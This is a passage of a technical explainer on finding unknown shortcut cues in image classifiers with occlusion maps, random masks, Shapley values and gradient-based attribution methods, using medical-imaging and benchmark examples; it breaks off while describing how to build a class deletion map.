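# Occlusion and attribution-guided deletion for finding unknown cues in image classifiers

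## The problem: a classifier may rely on a cue nobody has named

Occlusion and attribution-guided deletion are techniques for finding which parts of an image a classifier depends on. An investigator hides or deletes part of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Investigators use these techniques to audit neural networks that score well on a test but may rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. The techniques matter most when nobody knows beforehand what that cue might be.

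### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, say dog, tennis ball or car. A common kind is the convolutional neural network, which passes the image through a series of layers of learned filters. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class is

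$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, tennis ball and car become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here dog. Accuracy is the share of test images on which the predicted class matches the true label.

The probability a classifier gives to a class can change without affecting accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a prediction flips. If covering part of the picture lowers the dog logit from 4 to 2.5, the probability of "dog" falls to about 0.55, but the prediction is still "dog".

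Many medical classifiers sort images into disease or no disease, and researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of an image that changes a classifier's output, whether or not it is legitimate evidence for the class. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

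Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an example of this problem in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and one classifier, built with a technique that predates deep networks, recognised horses mainly by that tag. Removing the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

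Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from the first system and 1.2% of those from the second. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the images from the second system, partly because it detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. To test whether pneumonia networks used the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues resampled the data. With equal rates at both sites, a network reached an AUROC of 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 at a third hospital system in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, the best pooled result rose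 to 0.899, but the same network scored only 0.641 in Indiana.

An ordinary test misses a shortcut like this because the test images come from the same pool as the training images, so the shortcut works on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The training pictures showed stars only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A small network sorted new pictures of the same kind very well but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned location and not shape. Because location and shape both give the right answers on the original kind of picture, no score on such pictures can show which one the network uses.

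Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Shortcuts usually fail this way, but some also work on data from new sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even in images from new hospitals, so a COVID-19 classifier could rely on either cue and still pass an external test. It is safer to define a shortcut by the lack of a meaningful connection between the cue and the label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a similar criterion for what they call a spurious signal.

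### When the cue is known

If an investigator can name a cue and find it in the images, the test is simple: remove it and see what happens to accuracy. For a classifier $M$,

$$\Delta_M = \text{accuracy with the cue} - \text{accuracy with the cue removed}$$

where both terms use the same underlying images. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, a paper on networks that learn one task after another, call this quantity the masking delta. A positive value means that the classifier does better with the cue than without it, which they read as reliance. A negative value means, on their reading, that the classifier ignores the cue or that the cue does harm.

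Real numbers show why the sign needs care. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical ink, and also cropped the inked photographs down to the lesion. The percentages they report convert into these counts:

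| Images | Melanomas correct (of 23) | Benign moles correct (of 107) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ink | 23 | 49 | 55.4% |
| Without ink | 22 | 90 | 86.2% |
| Ink cropped away | 23 | 104 | 97.7% |

Here Δ is 55.4 minus 86.2, or about −31 percentage points. Although Δ is negative, the classifier is plainly sensitive to ink, which pushed its answers towards "melanoma". This corrected the answer for one melanoma but caused errors on 41 moles, so Δ is +4 points on the melanomas alone and −38 on the moles alone. The sign therefore depends on whether the cue agrees with the label in the test images, and a cue that misleads can matter as much as one that helps. Δ also depends on how the ink is removed. Measured against the cropped photographs, it is −42 points, because cropping also removes the surrounding skin.

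Sometimes the investigator can name a cue but has no clean way to remove it. Chest drains are the standard example. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so they are common in X-rays labelled pneumothorax. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This comparison is weaker than Δ because the two groups of images show different patients, and the disease may be easier to see in one group than in the other. It also requires correct drain labels. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

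### What is missing when the cue is unknown

In each of these tests, someone had already thought of the ink, the tag or the drain. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who has no such lead. She has to check a network that detects knee arthritis before a hospital deploys it, and she does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. She cannot compute Δ because she does not know what to remove.

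An unknown cue is one that the investigator cannot name or locate before the investigation starts, even if it is in plain view. The horse tags sat unnoticed in a public benchmark until Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps of what their classifier used. In a study by Zech and colleagues, a network told X-rays from a single hospital's inpatient wards and emergency department apart without an error. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by going through images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that one set of files had its greys inverted.

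Even a patient reader would miss other cues. Few people auditing an object classifier would suspect JPEG quality, for example. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixel values. They recompressed the training photographs of ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects, and varied how strongly the compression setting correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more a change of compression disrupted the trained network's recognition of objects.

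An investigator who cannot name the shortcut may still know where the legitimate evidence lies, and can hide that instead. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with networks trained on whole chest X-rays. For all five conditions tested, the networks did better on images with the lungs masked out than on images showing only the lungs. Legitimate evidence explains part of this result, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid can collect around them, but that explanation applies much less, if at all, to pneumonia. The test shows that there is useful information somewhere outside the lungs, but it does not identify the cue.

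### The substitute: delete whatever matters most

When the cue is unknown, an investigator can use the classifier's behaviour to choose which region to test. The investigator finds the part of the image that most influences the output, deletes it, and measures the drop in accuracy, as they would for a known cue. Deleting a region means replacing its pixels with other content, such as flat black or a blur.

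The procedure has two main forms, which differ in how they find the region. In an occluder sweep, the investigator slides a small patch, the occluder, over the image and records the output at each position. The resulting occlusion map shows where covering the image lowers the output most. Attribution-guided deletion starts from attribution maps, which score each pixel or region by its influence on a chosen output, often using the network's gradients. The investigator combines the maps from many images of one class into a single deletion mask for that class.

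Occlusion and attribution-guided deletion are both old methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs to test whether a network recognised objects or only their surroundings. In October 2025, Gu and Shi proposed both methods as proxies for when the cue is unknown, with a small fixed area to delete and Δ as the measure. They call the proxies imperfect and would treat the result only as a conservative indicator. Their experiments used a magenta square they had added themselves, so the proxies remained a proposal.

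### Influential regions and shortcuts

Occlusion and attribution-guided deletion find influential regions, but an influential region need not be a shortcut. In a sound classifier, the most influential region is the object itself. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When a grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball", since the ball was still visible. This is not a fault, because the network uses the dog's face to recognise the dog. Yet deleting the face from many such pictures would produce a large positive Δ.

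This changes what Δ can mean. With a known cue, the investigator picks the region independently of the classifier, because it contains ink and ink should not matter. A drop in accuracy is then informative, because a good classifier would not have shown one. With the substitute, the investigator picks the region because the output depends on it, so we should expect some drop whatever the region contains. For example, on one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures, the older classifier depended on the source tag, while a deep network with similarly strong test results depended on the horse and its rider. Deleting the region each classifier relied on most would probably make both perform worse, so the investigator can tell which one is faulty only by looking at what the region contained.

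A single classifier often mixes the two kinds of evidence. DeGrave and colleagues' maps for their COVID-19 networks sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look, and frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 melanoma classifiers and found that models with the same AUROC could produce quite different maps, one of which stressed the dark corners of the photograph. Such a map is a reason to distrust the model. They also caution that a map centred on the lesion does not prove the network has learned anything a doctor would accept, since the lesion's pixels can carry irrelevant patterns too.

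A proxy for an unknown cue must therefore do three things. It must locate the cue, so the map has to give its high scores to pixels the classifier uses. It must remove the cue without adding a new one, which is hard because a network can also react to the black rectangle that covers the cue. And it must measure the effect of losing the cue separately from the effect of damaging the picture. Any one of these can fail while the other two succeed, and Δ will still look plausible.

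Deletion cannot determine whether the cue is legitimate. Adebayo and colleagues leave that decision to domain expertise. It also depends on the task, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with photographs of land birds and water birds. The water behind a duck is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their own features, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the water is the evidence and the duck's features are a distraction. The pixels, the map and Δ could be identical in both cases. Similarly, a chest drain is fair evidence of a collapsed lung when sorting an archive of treated patients, but in an emergency department, as Zech and colleagues point out, a network that looks for drains could miss patients who have not had one put in yet.

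## Making an occlusion map with a sliding occluder

An investigator can make an occlusion map just by running the classifier, without access to its weights or gradients. Such methods therefore work even on a vendor's closed product, as Innani, You and colleagues note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026).

### The algorithm

The investigator chooses a class, a score for that class (such as its probability), the width $p$ of a square occluder, and the stride $s$, which is the number of pixels the occluder moves at each step. The sweep then runs as follows:

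1. Run the classifier on the original image $x$ and record the score $f(x)$.
2. Put the occluder in the top left corner, replacing the pixels under it with a fill such as flat grey.
3. Run the classifier on the covered image $x_k$ and record the drop $d_k = f(x) - f(x_k)$.
4. Move the occluder $s$ pixels along, or down to the next row, and repeat step 3 until it has passed over the whole image.
5. Give each pixel the average drop over all the positions that covered it.

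If $K_i$ is the set of positions that covered pixel $i$, its value on the map is

$$m_i = \frac{1}{|K_i|} \sum_{k \in K_i} d_k$$

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses this averaging rule with a 5×5 window that moves one pixel at a time. Other versions add up the drops instead. For example, the formula in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) divides each drop by the occluder's area and sums over positions. The difference matters near the edges, where fewer occluder positions cover each pixel. With a 32-pixel occluder and a stride of 16, four positions cover a typical pixel in the middle of the image, but only one covers a pixel in the corner. A sum can make the middle four times as bright as the corner for the same drop. Averaging is safer because hospital markers often sit in corners.

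The investigator should also keep the sign of each drop. A negative drop means that covering the region raised the score. In Winkler and colleagues' skin photographs, surgical ink raised the melanoma score of harmless moles, so covering the ink should raise the score for the correct class. A map that kept only positive drops would not show the ink.

### Zeiler and Fergus's experiment

For their grey-square test, Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. At each position of the square, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity in one feature map (the output of a single learned filter across the image). They chose the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

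They published maps for three photographs, including the Pomeranian with the ball. In the second, of a car, the chosen feature map responded most to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel. An auditor who looked only at the feature map might have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied mainly on the text. In the third, the feature map responded most to faces, but the probability depended on a dog. A feature map's strong response to part of an image is therefore poor evidence that the classifier's output depends on that part.

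Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects, because the probability of the correct class fell significantly when the square covered them. The results support that conclusion for their three photographs, but three photographs cannot show how often the network relies on the background instead.

### The number of runs

An occluder $p$ pixels wide with a stride of $s$ pixels has $(W-p)/s + 1$ positions along one side of an image $W$ pixels wide. On a 224×224 image, a 32-pixel occluder with a stride of 16 has 13 positions per side, so a sweep takes 13² = 169 runs of the classifier. With a stride of 8, it has 25 positions per side and takes 625 runs. For 1,000 images, including one run on each uncovered original, the totals are 170,000 runs with a stride of 16 and 626,000 with a stride of 8. On hardware that classifies 1,000 images a second, these take about three minutes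 and about ten minutes. A stride of 1 would take 37,249 runs per image, or more than ten hours for the whole set.

A large stride saves time but can leave a cue partly visible at every position. A square cue is guaranteed to be fully hidden at some position, wherever it lies, only if it is at most $p - s + 1$ pixels wide. With a 32-pixel occluder, that is 17 pixels at a stride of 16 and 25 pixels at a stride of 8. A 20-pixel tag might therefore never be fully covered at a stride of 16, and the visible part might be enough for the classifier.

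### Choosing the occluder's size

An occluder larger than the cue blurs the cue's location. Suppose a classifier relies on a tag 12 pixels wide, and its score falls only when the occluder hides the whole tag. A 32-pixel occluder can hide the tag from positions that together cover a region 52 pixels wide, about 19 times the area of the tag. If the occluder moves one pixel at a time, averaging recovers some detail, because the map peaks on the tag and fades with distance. The bright spot is still about 33 pixels wide at half its peak height, roughly the width of the occluder. With a larger stride, the peak can also spread beyond the tag or sit off centre.

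An occlusion map attributes a drop in the classifier's output to all pixels under the occluder, including pixels that had no effect on it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves a version of this for occluders that tile the image without overlapping, where a pixel's attribution score can include joint effects that involve only other pixels.

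An occluder much smaller than the cue may leave the classifier's output unchanged. In *SAM*, a study of how attribution maps depend on their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) placed a tennis ball on a black 224×224 background and swept occluders from 5 to 53 pixels wide across it. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, occluders of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. Even the 29-pixel square hides only about 15% of the ball, and the classifier could still recognise it from the rest. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the area marked on the map grew with the occluder until it was much larger than the ball.

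The right occluder size depends on the size of the cue, which the investigator does not know. A sweep at a single size may miss the cue, so a blank map is weak evidence that no cue exists. Sweeping at several sizes reduces this risk, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of sizes. Even small changes in size can affect the results. When Bansal and colleagues changed a 53-pixel occluder by one pixel either way, the maps looked almost identical, but for ordinary classifiers the error in locating the main object varied by about 10% of its average.

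### Choosing the score

The score can be the class's probability, its logit, or its margin, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. These scores can give different maps from the same runs. The table shows four possible effects of covering a region when the class under study is "dog". Logits are listed in the order dog, tennis ball, car.

| Effect of covering the region | Logits before | Logits after | Drop in probability | Drop in logit | Drop in margin |
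|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog falls by 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42 | 2 | 2 |
| Tennis ball rises by 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |
| All three fall by 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog falls by 2, from a very confident start | 10, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | 2 | 2 |

Probability, which Zeiler and Fergus used, is easy to read, but it hardly changes when the classifier is very confident, as the last row shows. The map can then be nearly blank even though a region matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses the logit as the score for classifiers with several classes. The logit can still change when the classifier is very confident, but it misses regions whose effect is to lower a rival class's logit. It also drops when the logits of all classes fall together, even though the prediction is unaffected.

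The margin best suits an audit that will later measure accuracy, because a prediction flips when the margin falls below zero. The investigator does not have to choose in advance, since each run produces every logit and one sweep can supply all three maps.

### Random masks

A sliding square tests one place at a time. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) instead cover about half the image at random, thousands of times, and compare the results. For each mask, they draw a coarse 7×7 grid and keep or cover each cell with equal probability. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smoothing its edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels. Deciding separately for every pixel would require far more samples and create fine patterns that can change a network's output by themselves.

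Let $M_j$ be the $j$-th of $N$ masks, with values from 0 (covered) to 1 (kept), and let $\odot$ stand for multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. The map value of pixel $i$ is

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_j)\, M_j(i)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value, here 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a simple reading of this formula: apart from the smoothing, $S_i$ is the average score over the masks that keep pixel $i$. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the overall average score and not zero, so only differences within the map carry information.

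The maps can reveal unexpected evidence. A network assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

They also compared RISE with a sweep by a 64-pixel square at a stride of 8. They deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area means that the map ranked influential pixels higher. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and the sweep 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 masks per image, each requiring one run of the network, while such a sweep takes 441 runs. The sweep also used only one occluder size. The result therefore does not show which method is better with the same number of runs.

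Random masks test several places together, but they don't save time. At 8,000 masks per image, 1,000 images need eight million runs of the classifier. Random sampling can also add noise to the maps, as the backgrounds of some maps from Petsiuk and colleagues show. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), changing the grid size altered both the map and how much maps differed between runs. Repeating the procedure with new masks is a simple way to check whether a faint spot is real.

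### Superpixels and adaptive search

Other methods save runs by changing the occluder's shape or choosing its positions more carefully. For example, the occluder can take the shape of a superpixel, which is a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, so its outline tends to follow visible edges. Covering 50 superpixels one by one takes only 50 runs. But a cue without clear edges, such as a faint tint, may be split among several superpixels or merged with its surroundings.

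The LIME method covers random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which ones remain visible. Each superpixel's coefficient becomes its value on the map. Bansal and colleagues found that LIME maps often changed with the random seed, but changing the number of superpixels made one measure of the maps' accuracy vary about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

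Adaptive search uses earlier results to decide where to look next. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) starts with large occluders and moves to smaller ones only where the effect exceeds the midpoint between the lowest and highest values on the current map. In a simple version, an investigator covers each quarter of a 224-pixel image in turn, then each quarter of the most influential quarter, and then does the same once more. This narrows the search to a 28-pixel square in 12 runs, while testing every such square takes 64.

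*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman, 2020) uses a statistical model to choose both the position and the size of the occluder. After each run, the model predicts the drop for every untried combination and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next run tests a combination whose predicted drop is large or highly uncertain. The paper used 200 runs per image and compared this with the 401,408 needed to try eight sizes at every pixel.

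That comparison exaggerates how many runs the method saves, since the ordinary sweep with a 32-pixel occluder and a stride of 16 takes only 169. Its main advantage is that 200 runs can cover a range of occluder sizes. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the adaptive maps put more of their total score inside a box around the labelled object than the exhaustive maps did. This is a doubtful measure for finding shortcuts, because a map that correctly highlighted a tag in the background would score badly. The smallest occluder was also 50 pixels wide, which is too coarse to locate a small tag precisely.

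A third option is to place occluders where the network's gradients are large, as Valois, Niinuma and Fukui do in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023). This method requires access to the network, and they acknowledge that gradients are noisy and do not always indicate the most relevant features.

### When two cues back each other up

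A sweep can miss a cue completely even with an occluder of the right size. Suppose an X-ray has two marks, A and B, far enough apart that the occluder never covers both. One classifier scores the image 5 if it detects either mark and 0 otherwise. A second classifier scores it 5 only if it detects both.

| What the investigator covers | Score if either mark is enough | Score if both marks are needed |
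|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A only | 5 | 0 |
| B only | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

For the first classifier, covering either mark alone doesn't change the score, so the map is blank even though the whole score depends on the marks. For the second, covering either mark lowers the score by 5. The map shows both marks but overstates their combined effect, because the two drops add up to 10 and the score can fall by only 5.

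*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the first case as saturation, in which the marks have already pushed the output as far as it will go. A sweep cannot detect saturation because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, it measures only what a region adds to an otherwise complete image.

Such backups exist in ordinary photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which a small patch was enough for a confident classification, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability when everything else was covered. By one of their counts,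 about 18% of the images had two or more such sets with no patch in common, though the averages they also report imply a higher share.

In an audit, the second "mark" may be the legitimate evidence. If a network can recognise a horse by either its shape or a source tag, covering the tag on a clear picture of a horse may change nothing. The tag would then matter mainly in pictures where the horse is hard to see or absent. Adaptive search is especially prone to this problem because it doesn't search a region more finely if covering it with a coarse occluder produces no drop.

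### Testing regions together

The most direct remedy is to cover several regions at once. A sweep with 169 positions has 14,196 possible pairs and 790,244 possible triples, and testing every pair on 1,000 images would take about 14 million runs. Shitole and colleagues reduced the number of runs with a beam search, which builds up sets one patch at a time and keeps only the most promising. Their widest search tried up to 225 sets at each step, or about 2,000 runs to reach sets of ten patches. However, they used an attribution map to choose which patches to try, so a patch that ranked low on the map might never be tested.

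Random masks sometimes cover both marks at once, so they can reveal a backup that a sweep misses. If each mask keeps A and B independently with probability one half, and either mark is enough for a score of 5, three masks in four keep at least one mark. The average score is then 5 when A is kept and 3.75 when an irrelevant pixel is kept, a difference of 1.25. This difference halves with every further backup, so with four interchangeable marks it is only 0.31 for each, which sampling noise can easily hide.

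The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, treats the regions as players and the score as the payoff. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the share of region $i$ among $n$ regions is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average amount that region $i$ adds when the regions appear in random order. If either mark alone is enough, the first to appear adds 5 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 2.5. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, regard an equal split as desirable for interchangeable features.

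The exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions. For 49 patches, that means $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, runs. At 1,000 runs a second, that would take about 18,000 years. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this calculation almost impossible for large images. Investigators therefore average over a sample of random patch orders. One order of 49 patches takes about 50 runs, so 100 orders take about 5,000 runs per image, comparable to RISE.

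Neither random masks nor Shapley values show whether the classifier needs both marks or either one is enough. In both cases, A stands out by 1.25 under random masks (2.5 against 1.25) and receives a Shapley value of 2.5. Once an investigator has two candidate regions, four runs per image can distinguish the cases, with nothing covered, each region covered alone, and both covered. If the drop from covering both is larger than the two separate drops combined, the regions can substitute for each other, and if it is smaller, the classifier needs them together.

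## Computing attribution maps and combining them across images

An investigator who has access to a network's weights can score every pixel without covering any of them. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradient of a chosen score with respect to all pixels, while an occluder sweep can take hundreds of runs. This difference matters when the cue is unknown, because the investigator needs maps of many images. However, several gradient-based methods can give a score of zero to a cue that the prediction depends on.

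### A classifier with two inputs

A tiny classifier shows how the methods differ. Its inputs are the brightness of a source tag, $x_1$, and the strength of a horse's outline, $x_2$. Its score for "horse" is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4\min(x_1, 1) + x_2$$

The tag adds at most 4 points, and brightness beyond 1 adds nothing. A network can implement this limit with a ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, because $\min(x_1, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show how gradients can fail.

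In the picture under study, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the score is 5. Removing the tag would lower it to 1, and removing the horse would lower it to 4. A useful map should therefore give the tag a much higher value than the horse.

### Gradients and saturation

The input gradient of pixel $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Many implementations show its absolute value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the horse and 0 for the tag, because making a bright tag slightly brighter or darker has no effect on the score.

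This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes as a flattening of the model's output around the input. The classifier's output depends on whether the tag is present, but small changes to the tag don't affect it, and a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value, a common variant, doesn't help because the product is still zero.

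Using a probability as the score adds a second source of saturation, as it does in a sweep. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the probability's gradient is about a thousandth of the gradient of the logit difference.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise added:

$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

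Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image shows how the score responds to small changes near that image, with $\sigma$ setting how far the copies spread. It is mainly used to remove speckle from gradient maps. It reduces saturation only if the noise is large enough to reach a part of the function that still slopes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, noise pushes the tag's brightness below 1 in about 2.3% of copies. The gradient in those copies is 4, so the tag's average gradient is only 0.09. With $\sigma = 1$, the average rises to 0.63, still below the horse's 1.

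### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the image. If $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of pixel $i$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along this path, then

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The result is each pixel's share of the change in score between the baseline and the image. In the example, the tag's brightness rises from 0 to 2 along the path. Its gradient is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 2. Multiplying this by the change in brightness gives the tag a share of 4. The horse's share is 1, and the two shares add up to 5, the full difference in score.

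Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and use it to check the calculation. They found that 20 to 300 gradient steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend adding steps if the error is larger. At 50 steps per image, 1,000 images need 50,000 gradient calculations.

Integrated gradients also detects cues that can substitute for each other, which a sweep can miss. If either of two marks is enough for a score of 5, so that $f = 5\min(A + B, 1)$, each mark gets an attribution of 2.5. Each also gets 2.5 if the classifier needs both marks and $f = 5AB$, so the attributions, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two cases.

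The choice of baseline can hide a cue, because a pixel that equals the baseline has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and therefore scores zero. With a black baseline, a melanoma classifier that relies on the dark corners of a photograph would get a map with nothing in those corners. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. When the colour of the cue is unknown, it is sensible to run at least two quite different baselines.

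### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If $A^k_u$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $u$, and there are $Z$ positions, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_u \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_u}, \qquad L_u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_u\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly the score responds to feature $k$, and the map shows where highly weighted features are active. In many networks for 224-pixel images, the last convolutional layer has only 7×7 positions. Each position corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square of the image, so the maps are smooth but coarse.

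Grad-CAM can saturate too, as *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out. Suppose one feature map responds to the tag with a value of 2, another responds to the horse with a value of 1, and a later layer applies the limit on the tag. The gradient for the tag's feature map is then zero, so Grad-CAM gives the tag a score of 0 and the horse a score of 1.

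Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which can cause a different error. If a text detector responds to both a corner tag and a road sign, but the classifier uses only the tag, Grad-CAM can highlight both. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging for this reason.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

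$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j$$

The rule divides the score itself among the pixels. It preserves the total at each layer, so the pixels' values add up to $f(x)$.

Attributions can add up to the correct total and still be divided wrongly among the inputs. The example's score can be written with a ReLU as $4 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + x_2$. For a bright tag, the ReLU outputs zero, so the tag receives nothing. The formula above ignores the constant 4, so the horse receives all 5 points. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding flat regions, but this basic rule does not. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this is because basic LRP reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input in ReLU networks. Sarpong and Commey add that this holds exactly only without constant terms. In practice, investigators usually apply different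 LRP rules to different layers, which changes the maps.

| Method | Question | Tag | Horse | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How does the score respond to a tiny change in this pixel? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | How does it respond on average, near this image? | 0.09 | 1 | One per noisy copy |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | How much of the change from the baseline comes from this pixel? | 4 | 1 | 20 to 300 |
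| Grad-CAM | Where are the features that raise the score? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | How does the score divide among the pixels? | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Only integrated gradients ranks the tag above the horse here. We can't tell from one artificial function how often real networks saturate in this way, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single map that is quick to compute. Integrated gradients produces grainy maps, so a threshold may select scattered pixels and leave a tag readable between them. Averaging the scores over small blocks before thresholding reduces this problem.

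### Building a class deletion map

A map of one picture may reflect peculiarities of that picture. Gu and Shi propose combining the maps of a whole class into one deletion map, but they leave the details open. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Divide the held-out images of the class into two sets, one for building the mask and one for measuring its effect. A mask tested on the images that produced it will partly fit their accidents.
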